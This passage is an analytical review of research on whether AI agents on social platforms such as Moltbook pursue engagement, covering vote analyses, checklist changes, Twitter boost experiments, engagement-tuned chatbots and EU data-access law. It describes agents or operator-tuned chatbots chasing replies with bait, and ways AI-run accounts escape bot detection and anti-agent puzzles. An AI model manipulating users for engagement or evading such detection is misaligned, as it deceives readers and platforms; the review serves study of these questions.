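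Timing is better at exposing coordination. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the first ten days of Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of these accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which would be very unlikely if the agents were independent. 10a Labs, which collected 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts, found two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Neither finding depends on a threshold for autonomy. An analyst who treats each account as a separate agent may therefore be studying one operator's script many times over.

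The number of operators is disputed. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. *Form Without Function* links almost all of 106,916 X handles to exactly one agent each and concludes that the site has no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because one person can create many handles. In the same data, 71.1% of the handles had neither a profile picture nor a description.

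### Telling AI-run accounts apart on ordinary platforms

On X or Reddit, an analyst usually wants to know whether a person or a program runs an account. Research on older bots treats regular timing as a sign of a program, but a language-model agent that posts selectively can escape this test. If it checks in every 30 minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of 0.95. The coefficient for someone who posts at random moments is 1, so this measure could separate the two only over a long record.

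If the same agent's timer goes off at fixed clock times, its posts will tend to appear at the same minutes past each half-hour, however many check-ins it skips. An analyst could look for that pattern directly instead of measuring how much the gaps vary. An operator could remove the pattern by adding a random delay of up to half an hour, so its absence would be weak evidence against a timer.

Checks at the moment of posting are not much more reliable. Moltbook began asking agents to solve a puzzle meant to keep people out. 10a Labs points out that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, and then post through the site's programming interface. Solving the puzzle therefore doesn't show who decided to post. On an ordinary platform, an agent's owner could solve a puzzle meant to keep AI agents out.

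General-purpose detectors are unlikely to do better, because the two bot detectors in the Twitter propaganda study often disagreed. The Reddit classifiers did well, but they were trained on a list of known trolls. Researchers would need a similar list of AI-run accounts, and it would go out of date as operators changed their models and prompts. Many accounts would also not fit either label, AI-run or human-run, because an agent may write most of the posts and a person the rest.

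### Do agents post more after a success?

*MoltNet*, which follows 148,000 agents through February 2026, reports that they "respond strongly to social rewards". It finds each agent's most upvoted post and calculates what share of the agent's posts came after it. It treats a share above 50% as a sign that the reward led the agent to post more. This inference assumes that an agent wrote the posts.

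This share averaged about 60% among the agents with the highest karma and fell steadily to about 35% among agents with a karma of 5, the midpoint of the sample. Even by *MoltNet*'s own standard, many of these agents posted less after their best post.

The standard is wrong for agents with few posts. If votes have no effect and each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the most upvoted, an average of (n − 1)/2 posts will follow the most upvoted one, a share of (n − 1)/(2n). That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 37.5% for one with four and 45% for one with ten. An average of 35% is therefore about what agents with three or four posts would show if they ignored votes. Low-karma agents tend to have short histories, so some of the difference between them and high-karma agents probably reflects how much they had posted.

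The formula never gives more than 50%, so the 60% needs another explanation. Growth in an agent's activity cannot explain it alone, because if every post is equally likely to be the best one, the best post falls in the middle of the sequence on average, even when later posts come faster. But the posts probably did not have equal chances. *Form Without Function* finds that the share of posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around 5 February, and votes may have become scarcer too. If an agent wrote ten posts when votes were easy to get and ten afterwards, and its best post is among the first ten three times out of four, then on average 60% of its posts will follow its best one, even though it never reacts to votes. If it also posts more in the later period, the share will be higher.

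This is hard to avoid in *MoltNet* because it selects the best post retrospectively from the whole history, so anything that affects when high scores occur also affects the result. A fairer test would compare agents that received many votes with similar agents that received few for a similar post on the same day. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) used a quasi-experimental approach of this general kind to estimate what human Reddit users would have done without the upvotes. It found that highly upvoted users went on to write posts that earned more positive feedback than they would have otherwise. Newcomers reacted most strongly, including in how often they contributed. *MoltNet* does not estimate what its agents would have done without the high scores.

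### Do votes pull agents away from their personas?

*MoltNet* also reports that success changes what agents write about. It used text embeddings to measure how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to its self-description, with 1 as the highest score. Across 9,214 agents, the average similarity fell from 0.345 before their most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents showed a decrease.

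Agents also drift away from their self-descriptions over time. In a separate analysis that did not consider votes, *MoltNet* found that among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity to their self-descriptions fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. If these agents were equally active each day, the average for the last six days was about 0.47, a drop of 0.04, which is slightly less than half the drop of 0.09 around the best post. The comparison is rough because the samples differ: the weekly analysis includes comments.

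Automated posts could account for the rest. Many accounts used Moltbook to create units of a token called mbc-20 by posting short lines of code. These lines make up 57.2% of all posts in *MoltNet*. On 9 February there were 356,389 of them, or 96% of that day's posts. The descriptions of the two vote analyses do not mention excluding them. For example, a token line might have a similarity of 0.10 to a typical self-description. If an agent's ordinary posts stayed at 0.345 and token lines made up about 36% of its later posts, its average would fall to 0.256 even if votes had no effect.

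It is also unclear whether these agents had a persona to drift from. *MoltNet* paired self-descriptions with posts and comments by randomly chosen other agents and found a median similarity of 0.49. If the two analyses use the same scale, then even before their success, the agents' posts resembled their own self-descriptions less than a randomly chosen agent's writing typically did.

The permutation test in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, described earlier, accounts for changes unrelated to feedback. That study is better designed than *MoltNet*, so its finding of almost no adaptation in the content of posts should count for more than *MoltNet*'s result. Neither study settles whether votes affect how often agents post.

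### What there is to learn from votes

An agent can adapt to votes only if different posts earn different numbers of them. *Form Without Function* finds that votes give an agent little to learn from. Of 1.3 million posts, 53.9% received no upvotes, as did 97.3% of comments. Upvotes had a correlation of 0.06 with post length and 0.02 with the presence of a link. There were only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes.

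This weakens the evidence that agents are indifferent to votes. In the model of a posting account, the reward from engagement is w·E(s,a), where E is the expected engagement from an action. If every available post has the same expected number of votes, this term is the same for all of them and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. An agent that gives votes a large weight will then behave exactly like one that gives them none. A finding that agents don't follow the votes is therefore evidence about w only to the extent that some kinds of post get more votes than others.

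Comments are more predictable than votes. Posts of up to ten words received a comment 16.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for posts of 500 words or more. An agent that pursued replies and could see its results would have good reason to write longer posts. Testing whether agents write longer posts after short ones go unanswered would therefore be more sensitive than testing whether they follow votes.

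Even so, a comment on Moltbook may be weak evidence of interest in the post. Half of all first comments arrived within about a minute, and 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. One post had 99,463 comments by the site's own count and two upvotes. *Form Without Function* attributes this to the checklist, which for most of the period included commenting but not voting. If agents comment because commenting is on the checklist, the comment count measures how many of them happened to check in.

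Karma is also hard to interpret. The highest-karma account in *Form Without Function* had 235,000 points from four posts, which suggests that some scores did not come from ordinary voting. The paper finds almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds a moderate one (0.43) and interprets it as a sign of trust between agents. A few extreme accounts can cause such a difference because they strongly influence this kind of correlation. *MoltNet* ranked its agents by karma, so it may have counted accounts with unearned scores among its most successful agents.

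Some accounts clearly wanted votes. Li found 118 identical posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", all from accounts with very irregular timing. Threads started by human-influenced accounts also drew 24.3 comments on average, compared with 14.7 for autonomous ones, which Li interprets as a pursuit of engagement. But the opening posts of those threads were also longer (119 words against 67), and longer posts get more comments whatever their author wants. The slogan is much better evidence because the aim is explicit, though it could be the aim of the person who wrote the slogan rather than of the agents that posted it.

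### Six changes to the instructions

*Form Without Function* also studied the instructions that Moltbook gives its agents. The researchers dated six changes to these instructions by comparing 41 copies of the site's instruction files, which the Internet Archive had saved between 30 January and 5 March. They measured what agents did before and after each change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measured before and after |
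|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
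| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes public, looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | Rewritten checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

The paper concludes that hard constraints change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance such as "upvote good posts" until it is an explicit step in the checklist. The limits on new agents are the clearest case. Their first-day activity fell by 88%, too large and sudden a drop to be a coincidence. But the agents may not have obeyed the limits. If the server refused the extra comments, the agents could have kept trying, and their attempts would not appear in the log.

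The other cases are less clear because every agent received each change at the same time, so there was no comparison group. After the cryptocurrency rule, such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the main community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These shares imply that all other posts in that community fell by about 79%, so most of the drop was part of a general decline after the February flood. The share fell to 15.1% later in the month, and the rule may have contributed to that.

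The 5 February change coincided with the burst of comments from Li's four accounts. These accounts mostly targeted new posts with few votes, so they would have raised the share of posts with a comment just before that share fell. Longer check-in intervals had also kept the number of posts down. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

The changes of 25 February and 1 March came too close together to separate their effects. Posting more than doubled after the first and halved after the second, but the drop may have been a return to normal, and posting stayed above its level before 25 February. No server enforces the checklist's new line on posting, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". If that line caused the drop, written guidance can matter as much as a hard limit.

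The new checklist also included explicit steps to upvote and to answer responses to one's own posts. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. These figures cover just four days after the change, but so far they give little support to the claim that agents do whatever the checklist includes.

### Objectives that sit in the instructions

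Despite these doubts, the changes matter for anyone inferring an agent's objective from a log. Suppose an agent posts at half of its check-ins, then at a quarter once the checklist discourages needless posts. Under the softmax rule with a noise level of 1, the log-odds of posting fall from 0 to −1.10. An analyst who has only the log will infer that posting has become less rewarding to the agent, perhaps because replies have become rarer. But the drop was caused by a line of text on Moltbook's server, with no change to the model or its owner's instructions.

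An agent can also seem interested in engagement because it is following instructions. The March checklist gives top priority to answering replies to the agent's own posts. An agent that followed it would post, check for replies and return to answer them, as would an agent that valued replies. Moltbook's skill file also suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its owner with that day. Li found that posts on the suggested topics averaged 38.2 upvotes, while other posts averaged 7.7. An agent that only followed the suggestions would therefore seem to have learned what gets upvotes.

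*Form Without Function* attributes behaviour that shifts when the instruction files change to the instructions, and behaviour that stays the same to the model. It attributes the agents' similar self-descriptions and flattering tone to the model, but this doesn't follow, because none of the six file changes was aimed at either. The paper also attributes agents' absence from threads they started both to a missing step in the checklist and to the model. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to run different models with the same instructions, or one model with different instructions.

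An analyst can partly correct for the effect of the site's own files, because they are public and reach every agent. If one account starts to post more on a day when the others do not, a change to the checklist probably did not cause the increase. But the account's owner may have edited SOUL.md, which outsiders cannot see.

The puzzle introduced on 25 February comes closest to a test of the agents themselves. A post stays hidden until its author has solved the puzzle, so an agent that optimises for responses has a reason to solve it. In the following week, the share of posts still waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, while the number of posts grew. Many accounts kept producing posts that nobody could answer, which suggests that they were not adjusting their behaviour to responses, at least not within a week. Some of them may have been simple scripts, and others may never have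 detected that their posts were hidden. The same update also loosened the rules on following, which could also have increased posting. A researcher who assigned votes at random would not face this complication.

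## Field experiments and audits: changing the feedback and watching the response

An experimenter can randomly choose which accounts get more responses. News events and new checklists, which make a passive log hard to interpret, then affect both groups alike, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the extra responses.

The experimenter also has to change how much more often bait gets a response than a plain post does, because the agent in the bait example that values responses chooses based on that difference. A single response doesn't change it. If an experimenter handed out extra replies at random, whatever the style of the post, this agent would not react. Nor would it react if both response rates rose by 0.2, because bait would keep its advantage of 0.4. Most experiments with people have changed the total amount of feedback instead, so they test whether people react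 to attention, not whether they choose their posts to get it.

### A boost for 1.6 million Twitter users

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter ranked tweets by the predicted chance that a reader would engage with them. For a random third of the users, the experiment multiplied this score by 16 for about two weeks, so readers saw these users' tweets more often and higher up. The boosted users could see the resulting engagement but not the boost. The researchers measured what both groups did in the two weeks after the boost ended.

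Boosted users received an average of 724 favourites, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. Afterwards they spent about six more minutes on Twitter over two weeks, an increase of 1%, and wrote 0.66 more tweets on top of an average of 38. But the extra attention was spread very unevenly. The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so many boosted users can hardly have noticed a difference. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence that people care little about engagement.

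Dividing the six minutes by the 456 extra engagements gives 0.8 seconds per engagement. The few accounts that gained thousands of engagements dominate this ratio, so Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimate the effect of one extra engagement for different kinds of user, based on their earlier activity, account age, country and other features. These estimates average 8.4 seconds. At least a quarter of them are negative, while the top 1% average 2.4 minutes. One extra engagement also led to 0.042 more tweets on average.

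The users in the top 1% tended to have older accounts, more followers and fewer active days. Mummalaneni and colleagues describe them as users who value engagement very highly, but the data don't establish this, because the experiment measured activity after the boost had ended, when new tweets no longer drew extra readers. Someone who wanted engagement and knew this would have had no reason to tweet more than before. The users who did tweet more may have expected the attention to continue, formed a habit or come back to answer replies. The experiment is good evidence that feedback changes later behaviour, but weaker evidence about what people want.

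The estimates per engagement also assume that the boost affected later activity only through engagement. Boosted users may have gained followers, which could have kept them active. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic sign of this bias, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. Their estimates apply to groups of users with similar features, so they would not show whether a particular account pursues engagement. The experiment also didn't record whether people changed what they wrote about or how they wrote.

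Earlier experiments were smaller and had mixed results, as Mummalaneni and colleagues recount. In 2013, Toubia and Stephen reported adding fake followers to randomly chosen Twitter accounts. They concluded that people post partly for enjoyment but more for their image. Two other teams directly changed the peer recognition contributors received and found no significant effect on later activity, perhaps because their samples were too small. In 2016, Eckles and colleagues used random encouragement to increase feedback and found a positive effect on average.

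### Chatbots that operators tuned for engagement

A company can choose its chatbot's objective and measure the effect on live users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this openly at Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot platform. They trained a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies, on signals collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot, based on the open model GPT-J, generated several candidate replies, and the reward model filtered out the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%.

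The filter makes this system pursue engagement, even if the language model's weights don't change. Suppose the model writes bait half the time, and the filter picks one of four candidates, choosing bait whenever it is available. The system will then send bait unless all four candidates are plain, so 94% of its replies will be bait. A model that wrote bait 94% of the time without a filter would look the same in the log. The operator can tell the two apart by looking at the rejected candidates and their scores.

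Chai assigned users to chatbots at random, so its test shows that selecting replies for engagement changes what people do, but not that the chatbot adapts. If users grew tired of a style, the filter would keep selecting it until someone retrained the reward model. Irvine and colleagues propose repeatedly retraining both the reward model and the chatbot's language model on the latest conversations, and a system run that way would adapt.

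Operators also have to decide which kind of engagement to pursue. Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), measures the share of a group's users who are active around time t and divides it by the same share in a control group. It approximates the decline in each group's activity as αt^γ. Suppose a new chatbot starts with 10% more activity than the control, but its γ is lower by 0.1. With t in days, the ratio is then 1.1 × t^(−0.1), which falls below 1 after about 2.6 days. The new chatbot would therefore look better than the control in a two-day test but worse in a month-long one.

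*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo with the most sessions had fewer exchanges in each, and those with the longest sessions came back less often. The paper cautions that these correlations can't show whether encouraging long conversations would drive users away. In Chai's randomised test, conversation length and retention both rose. The products differ, but the contrast illustrates why correlations across users are a poor guide to the effect of changing a chatbot.

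These operators knew how long people stayed, who left without writing anything and which version of the chatbot each person had used. Public logs don't include this information. An outsider who counts only replies could conclude that an agent ignores engagement when it is maximising time spent.

### A test for an AI-run account

The same approach can test whether an AI-run account chooses its style to get responses. A platform could show the account's bait to more readers in some randomly chosen periods than in others. In the bait example, bait would get a response with probability 0.6 when more readers see it and 0.2 when fewer do, while plain posts would stay at 0.2. Someone who doesn't know the schedule would label each post as bait or plain.

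As calculated earlier, the agent that values responses would write bait 58.9% of the time when bait works and 50% when it doesn't, while the one with only a taste for bait would stay at 58.9%. The number of posts needed in each condition to distinguish two shares p and q is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing 58.9% from 50% then takes about 490 independent posts per condition. A larger change to the response rates requires far fewer posts.

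| Response rates in the changed condition | Engagement-seeker's share of bait | Posts needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bait 0.4, plain 0.2 | 54.5% | About 2,000 |
| Bait 0.2, plain 0.2 | 50% | About 490 |
| Bait 0.2, plain 0.6 | 41.1% | About 120 |

Rewarding plain posts is therefore better than merely ending the reward for bait, if the platform can do it.

The agent also needs time to register each change. At the old rate, ten bait posts would draw two or fewer responses only about 1% of the time, but at the new rate they would do so 68% of the time. An attentive agent therefore has enough evidence to suspect a change after ten bait posts, which it takes about 17 posts overall to produce. If the researcher uses periods of 60 posts and discards the first 20 of each, thirteen periods per condition leave 520 usable posts in each condition. An account that posts once an hour needs 65 days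 to write all 1,560 posts, including the discarded ones, and the operator may well change the model or the prompt in that time. Alternating the conditions at random protects the comparison better than running one after the other, because a single change by the operator is then less likely to coincide with the schedule of conditions.

Posts by one account are rarely independent. In the earlier population of accounts that tended to repeat their last choice, accounts wrote bait 76% of the time after bait and 57% after a plain post, a correlation of 0.19 between neighbouring posts. This correlation raises the required sample from 490 to about 720 posts per condition. Adding accounts helps only if they are separate. Twenty accounts that share a prompt may all change behaviour on the day their operator edits it, so the researcher should randomise and analyse them as a group.

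If the share of bait falls when bait stops working, the account is adapting to responses, but the test doesn't show whether the model, its prompt or its operator is responsible. A cooperative operator can rule out their own role by leaving the prompt alone.

An unchanged share is harder to interpret, because the responses may never reach the model. Researchers can check whether the account answers the replies it receives, which would show that it reads them. An account can't answer a vote, so a test based on votes needs the agent's own records or confirmation from its operator that the scores reach the agent.

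### Consent and platform rules

An outsider could run this test with accounts that reply on command, but that would deceive other users and probably break the platform's rules. Mummalaneni and colleagues considered fake engagement unacceptable even for the platform itself, so they changed the visibility of tweets and left the responses to real readers. Planted replies would also weaken the test, because their text could influence the agent's next post whether or not the agent optimises for responses.

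Experimenting on an AI-run account can also affect its owner, who may depend on it for income, and its readers, who are often people and would see more bait for two months. A test in a private copy of the platform would be easier to justify. The owner would agree to run the same agent there with the same instructions, and the researcher would control every response. The owner should not know the schedule, and the agent should not be able to tell that the site is a copy. Hiding this from capable models may be difficult.

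### What audits of ranking algorithms measure

Researchers use similar experiments to audit platforms' ranking algorithms. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) say that such an audit must specify an intervention, an outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. An auditor may change a user's ratings and observe what the system then recommends, or change other users' ratings and observe whether the user's own ratings change in response. The second design resembles the test of a posting account, where the intervention is a change in the response rate for bait, the outcome is the account's later posts, and the metric is the difference in its share of bait.

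AI agents can replace the users in an audit. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 agents on X for 24 days after the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Accounts with the same persona shared a prompt but differed at random in the age, gender or location that X could see. The agents could ignore a post, like it, read its replies or follow its author, but they wrote nothing.

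X's algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. Changing a persona's visible age, gender or location made little difference on average. Effects for single personas were statistically significant about twice as often as chance predicts, so perhaps half of the significant effects are false positives.

Morosini and colleagues' ethics board exempted the experiment from full review. They cite a 2018 US court decision as allowing researchers to breach terms of service like X's, and they also consulted a law clinic. Such a ruling doesn't stop a platform from closing the accounts, and it doesn't apply outside the United States.

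In this audit, the researchers wrote the agents' instructions and inferred how the feed behaved. Someone studying an unknown posting agent has to infer the agent's aims instead, and the audit doesn't solve that problem. Suppose every agent on a platform writes bait half the time, without trying to get responses, and the feed shows bait to four times as many readers as plain posts. Bait then makes up 80% of what readers see. They may conclude that the agents are chasing engagement, although the feed alone produced the imbalance.

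An audit is still useful for studying agents because it helps to estimate how much engagement each kind of post is likely to get. If an audit shows that a feed favours bait, the analyst at least knows that an engagement-seeker would gain by writing it. If repeated audits show that the feed stopped favouring bait on a certain date, the analyst can compare an account's posts before and after that date.

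### What European law opens to researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes under Article 40. Independent researchers can get data that is already public on the site. Since 29 October 2025, "vetted" researchers at research institutions have also been able to apply for non-public data through national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. Any project must concern systemic risks, such as harm to elections, minors or mental well-being, so a study of AI agents that seek engagement would have to connect them to one of these risks.

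The non-public data include some of what a platform log lacks. According to VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, researchers can request profile information, relationship networks, and histories of content exposure and engagement. The Weizenbaum Institute also lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that the draft rules mention A/B tests, the randomised experiments that platforms run on their own features.

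| Missing information | Who normally has it | Can vetted researchers request it from the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| What the site showed the account before it posted | Platform | Yes |
| The account's full history of engagement | Platform | Yes |
| Results of past ranking experiments | Platform | Yes, according to the draft rules |
| The agent's prompt, memory and model | Operator | Only if the platform has them |
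| The reward used in training | Developer | Only if the platform has it |

The A/B tests may be the most valuable item because Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no right to run experiments, and a past ranking test has already assigned extra attention at random. If one account in a thousand were AI-run, a test as large as Twitter's would include almost 4,900 AI-run accounts, though researchers would still need to know which ones they were.

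The legal route to non-public data has so far yielded little in practice. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Coordinators are supposed to decide within 80 working days or explain a delay. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk on 16 September that they had not yet approved any. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe the rejection of their own request. Platforms must also publish catalogues of their data, which Bruns calls "underdeveloped and highly superficial". The regulation (EUR-Lex) lets researchers request data that a catalogue omits, but they then have to guess what the platform holds.

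By March 2026, X had rejected about three quarters of applications for access to public data, while TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to notes on Bruns's blog, snurb.info. The Commission has fined X for breaking the Act. In July it accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports.

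The law will soon cover more of the relevant services. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, as a search engine, and Reddit, which declared 57.2 million EU users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Both have until the end of December to comply (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*). Researchers may then be able to ask OpenAI for internal documents on whether it tests ChatGPT for engagement, but the request would probably not cover agents that other people build on OpenAI's models and run elsewhere. Moltbook appears far too small for designation.

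The Act also requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits, but these are not designed to identify an account's goal. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors mostly used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, and their methods differed widely. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording how the algorithms respond. They also cite a study in which TikTok attached the reason "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented, which is a reason not to rely on a platform's own explanations.

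The 2026 risk assessments pay more attention to generative AI. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it is unclear whether this figure covers all synthetic videos on the platform. The labels apply to videos rather than accounts, so they don't distinguish a person who posts one AI-made clip from an agent that runs its account alone.
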